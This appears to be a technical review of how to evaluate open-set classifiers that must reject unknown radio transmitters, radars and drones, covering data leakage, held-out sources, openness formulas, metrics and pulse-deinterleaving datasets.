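Mistakes in setting up such a test can greatly change the result. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* reports an early attempt in which the system correctly identified only 24% of images of enrolled cattle at a threshold meant to accept one unknown image in a thousand, and this figure varied by about 21 percentage points between runs. With a corrected test procedure, the system identified 94%.

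### Whole sources and whole recordings

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 40 transmitters and sets aside all recordings from 20 of them before training. Holding out only some of a transmitter's recordings isn't enough, because training on the rest would make it a known source.

The cattle researchers broke this rule at first. They reshuffled the animals into known and unknown groups after training the model, so some "unknown" animals had been in the training data. Their photographs also included 19 duplicate identities, where the same animal appeared under two names. If one name falls in the known group and the other in the unknown group, correctly recognising the animal counts as an error. At the strictest threshold, only one or two unknown images determine the cut-off, so a single duplicate can distort the result.

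The engineer must also divide the signals of the 20 known transmitters into training and test data. Short pieces cut from one long recording share the same background noise and the same path through the air, so splitting them at random between training and test data can inflate the test score. Shulman (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, using two drone models with four recordings each. With a random split of the pieces, a classifier scored 0.74 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts each class equally. When Shulman held out whole recordings instead, it scored 0.46, about the same as guessing.

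Shulman showed why by simulating recordings of two classes, with 20 measurements per piece of recording. Only one measurement depended on the class, and it allowed an accuracy of about 65% at best. The other 19 had random offsets that differed between recordings but were unrelated to the class. With eight recordings per class and offsets about twice as large as the noise, splitting the pieces at random gave an accuracy of 99.5%, while holding out whole recordings gave 51.5%, because the classifier had learned to recognise the recordings.

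A network can easily memorise labels when there are few recordings. Thomas Cover proved that a linear rule can split points in general position into any two groups if there are no more points than features. Even with twice as many points as features, it succeeds for half of all possible groupings. A network with 500 features could therefore memorise the labels of hundreds of recordings.

The leak in Shulman's drone test, which involved naming sources, can also distort a test of rejecting unknown ones. If the known test signals come from the training recordings, they look more familiar than they would in use, while every unknown signal comes from a new recording. The detector can then pass the test by separating new recordings from old ones, and in use it will reject known transmitters too. To prevent this, the engineer should take the known test signals from separate recordings, preferably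 made on a later day. Abdul Razak and colleagues, for example, tested their ship detector at least ten days after enrolment.

### A second group of unknowns

The engineer next divides the 20 held-out transmitters into two groups of ten. The first group is for development, such as comparing scores and choosing a threshold. The second is for one final run. If the engineer tunes the system on the same transmitters used in the final run, the result will usually be too good.

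The corrected cattle test used 124 known animals, 50 unknown ones for tuning and 75 other unknown ones for the final run. The researchers used the 50 to set thresholds that should accept 1% of unknown images. On the 75, one system accepted 1.03% and the other 2.44%. The second system was better when the researchers set the thresholds on the final test animals, which an operator can't do. The 94% figure also comes from a threshold set this way.

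*Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) also keeps the two groups of unknowns separate. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, are stricter. They keep unknown devices out of training and model selection, and set the threshold using known devices alone. Developers with no sources to spare can use unrelated inputs as the unknowns. *SmoothOperator*, for example, tunes a bird classifier with pictures of cars, but cars are much easier to tell from known birds than unknown birds are.

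### Repeats, averages and worst cases

A single choice of held-out sources may be unusually easy or hard. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020), in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, measured this effect with 163 Wi-Fi transmitters. They drew ten random selections of ten authorised and 63 unknown transmitters and trained ten networks on each selection. The median accuracy of detecting unknown transmitters differed by up to 9 percentage points between selections. Within a selection, the accuracies of the middle half of the networks spanned no more than 3 points, so the choice of transmitters mattered more than randomness in training.

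The choice of which class to withhold can even reverse a ranking, so testing with only one withheld class can be misleading. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) describes a system that recognises human activities from sensor data. The system did better than its rivals when the researchers withheld "dragging" from training, but its AUROC was only 0.295 when they withheld "running".

In *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, Dhifli and Diallo (2015) set out a standard procedure for repeating the test with different held-out classes. They list every possible combination of a given number of classes to hold out, then draw from the list at random without replacement. Their experiments used up to ten combinations.

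Averages should give each source equal weight, because some transmit far more than others. In an earlier paper by Hanna's group, *Deep Learning Approaches for Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* (2020), the number of packets per transmitter ranged from 200 to 1,500. Suppose a system rejects all 1,500 packets from one unknown transmitter and none of the 200 from another. Its detection rate is 88% across all packets, but 50% when averaged over the two transmitters.

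Even a fair average can hide a serious failure on one source. If a system rejects 98% of the signals from nine unknown radars and 5% of those from a tenth, the mean is 89%, so the worst sources need separate figures. The same applies to known sources. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between known image classes as the system rejected more unknowns, so they plot accuracy separately for the easiest and hardest tenths of classes.

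The number of sources also limits how much a test can prove. If a system rejects ten out of ten randomly chosen unknown transmitters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it would miss is about 26%, because $0.74^{10}$ is roughly 0.05. Testing more packets from the same ten transmitters doesn't lower that limit. For the same reason, the cattle study calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole animals rather than single images.

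### Openness

Many papers describe a test by its openness, which depends on how many of the classes are unknown. *FSOS-AMC* (2024), on recognising types of radio modulation, uses this formula:

$$O = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}}+N_{\text{test}}}}$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of known classes, and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number of classes in the test, both known and unknown. If a system knows eight transmitters and the test adds two new ones, one test class in five is unknown and openness is $1-\sqrt{16/18}$, or 0.057. With ten known and ten unknown transmitters, half the test classes are unknown and openness is 0.184.

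Openness values can seem low even when most classes are unknown. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) lists an image benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, and its openness is only 0.574.

Other papers use the same word for different quantities. *SphOR* (2025) omits the factor of 2 and divides by the number of test classes alone. Dhifli and Diallo simply divide the number of unknown classes by the number of all classes. The same test then gets three different values, and the same value can describe three different tests:

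| Definition | 8 known, 2 unknown | 10 known, 10 unknown | Unknown share of classes when openness is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSOS-AMC | 0.057 | 0.184 | 53% |
| SphOR | 0.106 | 0.293 | 36% |
| Dhifli and Diallo | 0.200 | 0.500 | 20% |

The original definition also has a term for the number of classes that the system must name, $N_{\text{target}}$, and its denominator is $N_{\text{target}}+N_{\text{test}}$. It gives the same result as the first formula if the system must name every class in its training data. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) points out that the definition has problems when the classes to be named differ from the training classes. This can happen when developers train on outliers. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tests, the network trained on ten authorised transmitters and 50 outliers, and the test set contained the ten authorised transmitters and 63 unknown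 ones. The original formula gives $1-\sqrt{120/83}$, or −0.20, which would make the test less open than a closed one.

Some people use "openness" to mean the share of test traffic that comes from unknown sources. No formula can convert this share into the other measures of openness, because two unknown transmitters out of ten might send half of all packets or one in a thousand.

Openness also doesn't measure how closely the unknown sources resemble the known ones, or how clean the signals are. Wang and colleagues tested their OpenMax system on six devices that transmitted either data or speech. At an openness of 0.33, overall accuracy was 99.9% for data and 81.9% for speech. Reporting the numbers of known and unknown sources, and of signals from each, is therefore more useful than reporting openness alone.

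### Measures that combine naming and rejection

Overall accuracy counts two things as correct: naming a known source correctly and rejecting an unknown one. If unknown signals are rare, it barely registers whether the system detects them. This example has 1,000 signals, 20 of them from unknown sources:

| System | Known signals named correctly (of 980) | Unknown signals rejected (of 20) | Overall accuracy |
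|---|---|---|---|
| Never rejects anything | 970 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Rejects unfamiliar signals | 931 | 18 | 94.9% |

The system that misses every unknown signal gets the higher score.

Real results can shift in the same way. One version of Wang and colleagues' system correctly named 93% of known signals and rejected 44% of unknown ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. If only 5% of the test signals had been unknown, its overall accuracy would have been 91%.

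The open-set classification rate, or OSCR, avoids this by keeping the two groups apart. Rabinowitz and colleagues define it with two quantities, written here for an unfamiliarity score $u(x)$ and a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta)=\frac{\#\{\text{known signals named correctly with } u(x)\le\theta\}}{\#\{\text{known signals}\}}$$

$$\text{Miss rate}(\theta)=\frac{\#\{\text{unknown signals with } u(x)\le\theta\}}{\#\{\text{unknown signals}\}}$$

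The OSCR curve plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the miss rate as the threshold becomes more lenient. Van den Bergh and colleagues note that the area under the curve can't exceed closed-set accuracy, because CCR equals that accuracy once the system accepts every signal. A system that separates known from unknown signals perfectly but classifies only 60% of the known ones correctly has an AUROC of 1 and an OSCR area of 0.6.

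The area still averages over thresholds that nobody would use, an objection Rabinowitz and colleagues make to both OSCR areas and AUROC. An operator who can tolerate missing 1% of unknown signals needs to know the CCR at that point on the curve.

Another common measure is the share of unknown signals that the system accepts when it is set to accept a fixed share of known signals, often 95%. At that setting, the measure is called the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. It can rank methods differently from AUROC and OSCR. In Zhang and colleagues' test with three withheld waveform types, scoring by the largest logit gave the best AUROC and OSCR, but its FPR95 was 91%, against 71% for the researchers' proposed method.

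Results are comparable only if they use the same fixed share. Yao and colleagues fix it at 90%, and their system then accepts 4.7% of unknown signals. At the threshold they intend for deployment, it accepts 0.75%.

The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are equal. Biometric studies such as *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) often use it. It summarises performance in one number, but few operators want the two error rates to be equal, and the term can describe performance on two different tasks. The better of the two cattle systems had an equal error rate of 0.07% when it checked whether two images showed the same animal, and 1.63% when it checked whether an animal was enrolled at all. The second task is harder because the system will accept an unknown animal that resembles any one of the 124 enrolled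 animals.

### An early test with 163 transmitters

Hanna and colleagues used a grid of Wi-Fi devices one metre apart, with a receiver near the centre. They recorded packets on five days and kept the last day for testing. The networks received only the first 256 I/Q samples of each packet, which contain the fixed preamble. The main measure was the average of the detection rate and the share of authorised signals accepted, so guessing gives 50% however rare the unknown signals are.

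Their most successful design has a separate yes-or-no output for each authorised transmitter and rejects a signal if every output is "no". It can train without outliers, because signals from one authorised transmitter serve as counterexamples for the others. It therefore detected unknown transmitters better when there were more authorised ones. With more than 20 authorised transmitters, its average accuracy on the training days exceeded 90%.

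An autoencoder showed the opposite trend. It was the best method with three authorised transmitters but became worse as the number grew. Hanna and colleagues think that with more transmitters it learned to reconstruct Wi-Fi signals in general, including those of unknown devices.

Training with known outliers helped considerably. In the earlier paper, training with ten authorised transmitters and 25 outliers gave an average accuracy of 96.8% on 30 unknown transmitters, while average accuracy without outliers never exceeded 90%. The later paper used 50 outliers and reached 98%. The outliers were in the same grid as the unknown transmitters and used the same kinds of Wi-Fi modules, so they might help less in detecting a rogue device of another make.

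On the last day, the average fell from 98% to 80%. Detection of unknown transmitters hardly changed, which makes sense because the network had learned no fingerprints for them that could go out of date. But it rejected many more authorised transmitters. An average of 98% means that detection was at least 96%, so if detection stayed the same, the false-alarm rate on the last day was between 36% and 40%. Recording the authorised transmitters on more days reduced false alarms but didn't eliminate the drop. Testing only on the training days would not have revealed this problem.

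Hanna and colleagues also compared four network designs. The largest was the best at naming authorised transmitters but was worse at detecting unknown ones than some of the smaller designs, so a more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. They suggest that each of its large separate branches memorised the other authorised transmitters instead of learning what was distinctive about its own. Among the other three designs, though, both abilities declined as the networks shrank.

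### Cues that deployment removes

A test can follow all these steps and still be too easy if its signals contain a cue that will be absent in real use. Krasnov and colleagues examined one such cue, the message itself. Their detectors learn features without labels and group the training signals into clusters. They then compare a new signal's distance from the nearest cluster centre with the distances of that cluster's training signals from the same centre.

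To test devices that all send the same message, Krasnov and colleagues used preambles from six Wi-Fi transmitters and held out each transmitter in turn. All seven versions of the detector had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. To test devices that send different messages, they cut short pieces from long recordings of 16 other transmitters and held out two at a time in five rounds. With raw I/Q samples, the AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They think the detectors grouped these signals by message instead of by transmitter.

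Changing the input representation recovered part of the loss. The researchers divided the plane of I and Q values into a 60-by-60 grid and counted how many samples fell into each cell. The counts discard the order of the samples, and so most of the message, but a consistent distortion still changes their pattern. The best AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.72. However, six of the 13 versions with this input scored within 0.03 of 0.5, so the new representation worked only with some networks and training methods.

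The dataset with the same messages and the one with different messages also differ in their devices and recording conditions, so the messages may not explain the whole drop. Krasnov and colleagues checked the test results every 15 rounds of training and reported the best ones, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. The effect of the grid is easier to interpret because both inputs came from the same 16 transmitters.

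The same-message test's AUROC of 0.99 may be relevant for a receiver that knows the radio standard and can always find the preamble. The 0.5 to 0.7 range is a better guide if the receiver picks up random parts of unfamiliar transmissions.

If each device transmits its own address, a network can also learn to identify devices by address and ignore their hardware. Hanna's group therefore gave all their transmitters the same fake network addresses. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) warns of a similar shortcut in datasets with one transmitter per file. Each file has its own channel conditions, so a model can tell the files apart without learning anything about the transmitters.

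Such cues are hard to spot because people can't read raw radio signals, as *Tracking UWB Devices Through Radio Frequency Fingerprinting Is Possible* (2025) notes. A simple check is to record the same transmitter twice and train a classifier to tell the two recordings apart. If the classifier succeeds on segments it wasn't trained on, the recordings contain a cue that doesn't identify the device, and an unknown-source detector could be relying on it too.

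## How often radar classifiers miss new emitters

Xu and colleagues point out that researchers have done little open-set work on individual radars. Their own test holds out only one radar, but they report figures for both known pulses lost and unknown pulses accepted.

### One held-out radar

Xu and colleagues used pulses from three radars, each transmitting at four frequencies between 15,800 and 16,340 megahertz, and trained a separate classifier for each frequency. When the training data included all three radars, the classifiers correctly identified the source of 97.55% of the test pulses on average.

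For the open-set test, the system was trained on radars 1 and 2, and radar 3 was held out. At each frequency, the test contained 2,000 pulses from each known radar and 20,000 from the unknown one. On average, the system correctly identified 91.78% of pulses from the known radars and rejected 87.64% of those from radar 3. It accepted the other 12.4% of radar 3's pulses, about one in eight, as coming from radar 1 or radar 2. It also got 8.2% of the known radars' pulses wrong, either by rejecting them or by confusing the two radars. The published figures don't separate these two errors.

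The rejection rule probably accounts for much of that loss. The system learns a reference point for each known radar, similar to a reciprocal point, and scores pulses against these points. It accepts a pulse only if the top score lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores for the matching radar, so the rule excludes a tenth of the training pulses by design. Three extra penalties during training push the reference points apart and keep each radar's features compact. Without these penalties, detection of radar 3 at the lowest frequency fell from 95.4% to 78.1%.

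The table shows how many of radar 3's pulses each method identified as coming from a known radar. The softmax and reciprocal-point systems correctly identified about 90% of the pulses from known radars at every frequency.

| Frequency (MHz) | Missed, softmax | Missed, reciprocal points | Missed, Xu and colleagues | Known pulses named correctly, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,800 | 29.7% | 12.3% | 4.6% | 89.8% |
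| 15,920 | 37.2% | 17.4% | 15.1% | 89.8% |
| 16,220 | 42.8% | 27.2% | 23.1% | 93.8% |
| 16,340 | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 93.7% |
| Average | 33.2% | 18.4% | 12.4% | 91.8% |

Xu and colleagues' method missed the fewest pulses at every frequency, but its miss rate for the same radar was five times as high at 16,220 megahertz as at 15,800, so an operator can't rely on the average. The comparison also omits a carefully trained classifier scored by its largest logit, which did about as well as reciprocal points on photographs. Reciprocal points remain popular for radar. For example, *Open set recognition of radar specific emitter* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) also applies them to individual emitters.

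The 20,000 unknown pulses give a precise miss rate for radar 3, but they don't show how much that rate varies between radars. A classifier that detects one randomly chosen radar could still fail on up to 95% of the others, by the calculation used earlier for ten transmitters.

Radar 3 may also have been unusually easy to detect, because its pulses last 8.7 microseconds and those of radars 1 and 2 last 9.8. With the settings that Xu and colleagues list, a pulse from either known radar fills the network's window of 1,000 samples almost exactly, while a pulse from radar 3 leaves about 110 samples for the software to fill with zeros. A receiver that measures pulse width could therefore recognise radar 3 as new without any fingerprint. The system still missed one pulse in eight, which suggests that it made little use of this cue. Holding out radar 1 or 2 would have been a harder test, because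 those two have the same pulse width.

The recordings may also cover very little time. The radars send a pulse every 20 microseconds, so the 30,000 pulses available for each radar at each frequency would last only 0.6 seconds if they were consecutive. In the closed-set tests, Xu and colleagues divided the pulses at random between training and test data. With a random split, a network can score well by recognising the recording instead of the transmitter, as in Shulman's drone experiment.

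Training a separate classifier for each frequency also avoids having to recognise a radar after it changes frequency, as many do during operation. Xu and colleagues trained a closed-set classifier on all three radars at 15,920 megahertz and tested it at the other frequencies. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 90.4% at 16,220 megahertz, 68.2% at 16,340 and 65.1% at 15,800. Guessing would give 33%. They attribute the differences to frequency offsets that vary between settings. Some of the drop may come from the receiver, because their processing splits the signal into channels and changes its spectrum. They didn't test whether the open-set system rejects a known radar that has changed frequency, but it could easily reject far more than 8% of that radar's pulses.

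### Twelve transmitters from one batch

The BladeSEI dataset by White and colleagues has more transmitters than Xu and colleagues' data and includes repeated sessions. Its 12 transmitters are small software-defined radios, which can send almost any waveform and were set up to imitate radars. White and colleagues recorded them over the air in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb reflections. Each radio sent a plain pulse lasting 10 microseconds and a chirp, a pulse whose frequency swept across 40 megahertz in 50 microseconds. Four receiver channels with different combinations of antenna and amplifier recorded the same pulses, about 4,000 per channel in each recording.

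White and colleagues also strengthened the fingerprints by setting each radio's analogue filter to a bandwidth of 20 megahertz, half the width of the chirp. The beginning and end of the chirp therefore fall outside the range that the filter passes cleanly, and filters in different units distort those parts differently. This partly offsets the difficulty of using devices from a single batch.

The published baselines include no unknown transmitters, so they give no miss rate. One network told all 12 devices apart almost perfectly on strong signals, but its macro-F1 was only 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on chirps when the signal was 10 decibels stronger than the noise. These figures are somewhat optimistic because White and colleagues split pulses from the same recordings into training and test data, and kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the test data. They leave performance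 across channels, days and temperatures to future work.

The data would still support a much better open-set test than data from three radars. An engineer could train on eight transmitters from the first day and test on all 12 from the second. The four unknown transmitters can be chosen in 495 ways, so each device can serve as an unknown many times. All the test pulses would come from a new day, so a detector that responds only to the change of day would also reject the eight known devices. Real radars would need a separate test, because their high-power transmitters may leave different fingerprints from those of a small radio.

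### New waveform types

Research on recognising waveform types usually assumes that every signal belongs to one of a fixed list of types. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys this research up to January 2026, defines the task as deciding which type in a predefined set $\{Q_1, \ldots, Q_K\}$ most probably produced the received signal. The definition includes no option for a type outside the set, so a classifier that follows it must assign a signal of a new type to one of the listed types.

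The result of an open-set test depends heavily on which waveform type the researchers withhold from training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set recognition of LPI radar signal based on reciprocal point learning*, simulated eight types used by low-probability-of-intercept radars, which are designed to be hard for other receivers to notice. Five of the eight, the Frank, P1, P2, P3 and P4 codes, are close relatives that imitate a frequency sweep with a series of phase steps. If the Frank code is withheld, the classifier has still trained on four similar types and may well accept the new signal as one of them. Costas signals, which hop between separate frequencies, are a much more distinctive unknown.

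A classifier may also wrongly reject a known waveform type when its settings are new. Han and colleagues' simulated binary phase codes, for example, have 7, 11 or 13 elements. A five-element code is still a binary phase code, so a waveform classifier should identify it as one. An unfamiliarity score may flag it as unknown, because the signal differs from everything in training.

The earlier test with three withheld waveform types gave miss rates of 71% to 92% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Xu and colleagues had a much lower miss rate of 12%, but their system failed to recognise a larger share of known signals and had only two known classes with which it could confuse a new one.

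Ritchie, White and Hosford's *RadarML Dataset* contains recorded waveforms of seven modulation types, which would allow a broader test. Withholding each type from training in turn would give seven tests on real signals, and the worst result would matter more than the average.

Jamming signals, which are meant to disrupt radars, present the same problem. *An Open-Set Recognition Method for Active Radar Jamming Signals* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current methods for recognising jamming struggle with unknown kinds.

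### Sorting a mixed pulse stream

Deinterleaving is the sorting of mixed pulses by emitter. Errors at this stage can hide a new radar, or make it seem that there is one when there isn't, before a classifier receives any data.

Older methods look for regular intervals between pulses. If a radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, a histogram of the time differences has a peak at 1,000. This works well for radars with a constant interval, but many modern radars vary theirs. Neural networks can also use frequency, pulse width and direction, but many have a fixed number of outputs, one for each emitter. Such a network has to assign pulses from an additional radar to one of the existing outputs.

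Gunn, Hosford and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Pulse Deinterleaving with Transformer Based Deep Metric Learning*, avoid fixed outputs. Their network converts each pulse into a point in an eight-dimensional space, taking the surrounding pulses into account. During training, it compares a pulse $z$ with another pulse $z^+$ from the same emitter and a pulse $z^-$ from a different one:

$$L = \max\{\,d(z, z^+) - d(z, z^-) + \alpha,\; 0\,\}$$

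Here $d$ is the distance between two points and $\alpha$ is a margin, which Gunn and colleagues set to 1.9. If a pulse is 0.5 away from another pulse from the same emitter and 1.0 away from a pulse from a different emitter, the loss is 1.4. The loss falls to zero only when the different emitter's pulse is at least 1.9 farther away than the matching one. After training, the HDBSCAN algorithm groups the points into dense clusters. It determines the number of clusters itself and can label isolated pulses as noise.

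Two measures describe clustering errors. Homogeneity is 1 if each cluster contains pulses from only one emitter, and completeness is 1 if each emitter's pulses are all in the same cluster. Suppose a recording contains 60 pulses from a known radar and 40 from a new one. If the software splits the known radar's pulses into two clusters of 30 and puts the new radar's pulses in a third, homogeneity is still 1 but completeness falls. The operator sees three radars instead of two, which resembles a false alarm when the operator is looking for new emitters. If the software puts all 100 pulses in one cluster, completeness is 1 but homogeneity is 0, and the operator sees only one radar, which resembles a miss.

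Gunn and colleagues tested their network on 10,000 simulated recordings of 1,000 pulses each, with two to 20 emitters per recording. Homogeneity was 0.938 and completeness 0.853, so the network split emitters more often than it merged them, and it usually found too many emitters. A recurrent network of similar size had a homogeneity of 0.856 and tended to find too few. Gunn and colleagues prefer splitting because a later step could join the fragments. Splitting is also the safer error when the aim is to notice new radars, but only if that later step is built, because otherwise the fragments become false alarms.

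The clustering settings can also hide a radar that transmits very little. Gunn and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 20 pulses, so an emitter with 15 pulses in a recording can't form its own cluster. HDBSCAN either labels its pulses as noise or assigns them to another emitter's cluster. A lower minimum would allow such emitters to form clusters but might also produce more fragments.

Gunn and colleagues don't say whether the test included kinds of emitter absent from training. Their scores therefore show that the network can sort an unknown number of emitters, but not that it can sort unfamiliar kinds.

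### The Turing dataset and a test on it

Until recently, researchers tested pulse sorters on private data, which made results hard to compare. *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset* (Gunn, Hosford and colleagues, 2026) provides a public alternative with 6,000 simulated recordings and almost three billion pulses. Half the recordings simulate a receiver that covers all frequencies up to 18 gigahertz at once, and half simulate one that scans through them in steps of 500 megahertz. The simulator draws individual emitters from 68 transmitter types and gives them different operating modes, such as hopping between frequencies or alternating between several pulse intervals. Each pulse has the five standard measurements and a label identifying its emitter.

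The designers allowed up to 110 emitters per recording in the test set, though their published statistics show a maximum of 90. In the most extreme recording, one emitter accounts for 99.7% of the pulses. The designers think this imbalance is probably exaggerated. The median emitter contributes only 2.4% of a recording's pulses, so small clusters matter.

The dataset comes with a public challenge that ranks systems by V-measure, which combines homogeneity and completeness. The designers don't report withholding any of the 68 types from the training data, so a test recording may contain a new emitter of a familiar type, but nothing indicates that it contains a new type. The test data differ from the training data in other ways. In the wide-open receiver mode, the average pulse lasts 1.3 microseconds in the test set and 4.7 in the training set. A low score could reflect such differences as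 much as difficulty with new emitters.

Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, tested a similar network on ten large files from the dataset. They paired clusters with true emitters to calculate an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, and their best system scored 0.58. It produced about 19 clusters in an average window of 256 pulses, roughly twice the number of active emitters, which was about nine. Clustering the raw measurements without a network did worse, giving 38 clusters and an F1 of 0.38.

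Agnihotri and Kaur call this an open-world test because the system isn't given the number of emitters in advance. But they trained on the first 70% of the pulses in each file, validated on the next 15%, and tested on the last 15%, so any radar that transmitted throughout a file is in both the training and the test data. A few radars may have switched on only near the end of a file, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately. The 0.58 therefore mostly measures how well the system sorts later pulses from emitters in its training data, and sorting pulses from new emitters could be harder.

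The comparison with a closed-set network is also difficult to interpret. That network had an F1 of 0.58 too, which seems to suggest that clustering brought no benefit, but the same table lists an average of 12 clusters for it, more than its five fixed outputs could produce.

In simpler simulations from the same study, with five emitters, the best system sorted pulses with an F1 of 0.83. This fell to 0.75 when the researchers deleted 30% of the pulses, and to 0.73 when they combined lost pulses, false pulses and timing errors. In a separate comparison, the network scored 0.87 when it received a continuous encoding of each pulse's arrival time, but 0.37 when it received only the order of the pulses.

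Slow processing could also cause misses. The complete system processes about 15,000 pulses a second, with clustering taking 88% of the processing time. The Turing dataset's wide-open recordings average 959,000 pulses each, or about 96,000 a second over their nominal ten seconds. A receiver using this system in such an environment would have to skip most pulses, so it could miss a radar that transmits only briefly.

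### Clusters have no names

Clustering avoids forced labels because it groups signals without a list of known radars. A new radar can form its own cluster, just as a known one can. But the clusters are only numbered arbitrarily, so the output doesn't show which ones come from new radars.

In the 2025 system by Gunn and colleagues, a cluster's position doesn't identify the radar that produced it. The system rescales the measurements separately for each recording, for example by subtracting the average frequency of its pulses. A radar at 9,300 megahertz therefore gets a high value if the other radars use lower frequencies and a low value if they use higher ones. Training also compares only pulses from the same recording. As a result, the same radar can end up in a different position in another recording because the other radars have changed.

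To find new emitters, the operator has to compare the original measurements or signals from each cluster with a library of known radars. This is again an open-set problem, because it needs an unfamiliarity score and a threshold, but it is somewhat easier because the system can combine evidence from many pulses. Suppose the system misses 12.4% of a new radar's pulses, as in Xu and colleagues' test, and takes a majority vote over 25 of them. If the errors were independent, the vote would mistake the new radar for a known one about twice in a million attempts.

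Errors from a single transmitter are seldom independent, though, and voting makes things worse if most of them are the same mistake. If a radar is so similar to a known one that the system misses 60% of its pulses, the same vote would miss the radar about 85% of the time. The vote can also fail if the sorting software wrongly merges the new radar's pulses with those of a more active known radar, because the known radar then wins and nobody notices the new one.

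### Why researchers rely on simulation

Real recordings of radars are scarce mainly because many radars are military. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization*, blame the confidentiality of the emitters. Agnihotri and Kaur add that secrecy rules and arms-export controls prevent researchers from publishing operational intercepts. Cost also matters. White and colleagues note that research on communications devices has benefited from cheap, widely available hardware.

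Some public data avoid these restrictions by covering a narrower task. For example, *RF Dataset of Incumbent Radar Signals in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band* (Caromi, Souryal and Hall, 2019) provides signals for a band where other users must give way to radars. A sensor in that band needs to detect when a radar is present but doesn't need to identify which one it is.

Even researchers with access to real intercepts have trouble labelling them. The receiver has no record of which radar sent each pulse, so the labels usually come from existing sorting software. Gunn and colleagues (2025) explain that a network trained on such labels learns to copy that software, including its mistakes. They knew of only one paper on pulse sorting that used real data.

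A simulator labels every pulse correctly and lets researchers change one condition at a time. Wu and colleagues used one to study the effects of lost and false pulses. They simulated ten emitters, all included in training, and trained networks to recognise each from the intervals between its pulses. In training, 20% of the pulses were missing and false pulses amounted to 40%. A standard network reached 92.5% accuracy under those conditions, but 48.2% when half the pulses were missing, false pulses amounted to 80% and timing errors were larger.

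Accuracy also fell, to 85.6%, when the test data had fewer errors than the training data, because the network had adapted to a particular level of disturbance. This experiment suggests that a change in reception could make known radars look new, but it doesn't measure how often classifiers miss new emitters. Wu and colleagues' own method, which adds varied disturbances during training, raised accuracy to 92.7% on the cleaner data and 72.6% under the worst conditions.

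Simulation could also provide the large hold-out tests that radar research lacks. The Turing dataset has 68 transmitter types. A researcher could train a system without any pulses from 20 of them, then measure how often it merges pulses from those types with pulses from other emitters. Repeating this with other sets of 20 would show how much the result depends on the choice of types. This would show far more about variation between emitters than holding out one radar.

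The result would still apply only to the kinds of novelty the simulator can produce. The Turing dataset assumes a direct path from each radar to the receiver, with no reflections. Agnihotri and Kaur warn that simulated pulses also don't capture every distortion from real receivers and unusual propagation. A system that performs badly even under these idealised conditions probably isn't ready for use, but good results don't rule out failure on real signals.

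The Turing dataset cannot be used to measure how often classifiers miss new individual radars, because it reduces each pulse to five measurements and omits the waveform that carries the radar's fingerprint. A simulator could generate full waveforms with artificial hardware flaws, but its designers would have to decide how much those flaws vary between devices. That choice would largely determine the miss rate, so a trustworthy estimate requires recordings of many real radars.

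## How often classifiers miss new wireless devices and drones

Wi-Fi devices, LoRa sensors and small drones are much easier to buy and record than radars, so researchers have run more open-set tests on them. Published miss rates range from about 1% to 39%. In most of these tests, the known devices transmitted under nearly the same conditions in training and testing, so the results are probably better than an operator would get in use.

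### One score for two kinds of error

Wen, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Open-set specific emitter identification based on CNN-FAN*, trained a network on eight transmitters from WiSig, a public collection of Wi-Fi recordings. They used OpenMax to reject unknown transmitters and added a training penalty that pulls each transmitter's signals towards their average. The system handled 95% of all signals correctly when the test included two unknown transmitters (openness 0.057) and 84% when it included eight (openness 0.184), although the second figure appears elsewhere in the paper as 86.4%.

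The system's overall accuracy falls as the number of unknown transmitters grows, but the drop could come mostly from the changing mix of signals, which affects overall accuracy. Known transmitters send 80% of the signals in the first test and 50% in the second. A system that named every known signal correctly and rejected 73% of unknown ones in both tests would score 94.6% in the first and 86.5% in the second, almost exactly the higher published figures.

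The published scores give only loose limits on each type of error. With two unknown transmitters, the system missed at most 26% of unknown signals and wrongly rejected or misidentified at most 6% of known ones. With eight unknown transmitters, it missed at most 32% of unknown signals.

Overall accuracy also makes weak methods look better than they are. Without the extra penalty, the system scored about 85% with two unknown transmitters, only five points more than a classifier would score by identifying every known transmitter correctly and rejecting nothing. With about five unknown transmitters, one rival method scored 54%, below the 62% that classifier would have scored.

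Wen and colleagues chose the rejection threshold that gave the best accuracy on test data containing two unknown transmitters. They also used a single receiver and split each transmitter's signals at random between training and testing. These choices probably inflate the results.

### Few labelled signals

In *Few-Shot Specific Emitter Identification Using Open-Set Recognition Classifiers*, Mohammed, Li and colleagues designed a system for operators who have only a few labelled recordings of each device. They tested it on Wi-Fi devices, aircraft transponders and radios from a laboratory testbed. The system identified 89.9% of signals correctly when all the signals came from known devices. At an openness of 0.6, the hardest setting, it detected 64.0% of unknown signals and attributed the other 36.0% to known devices.

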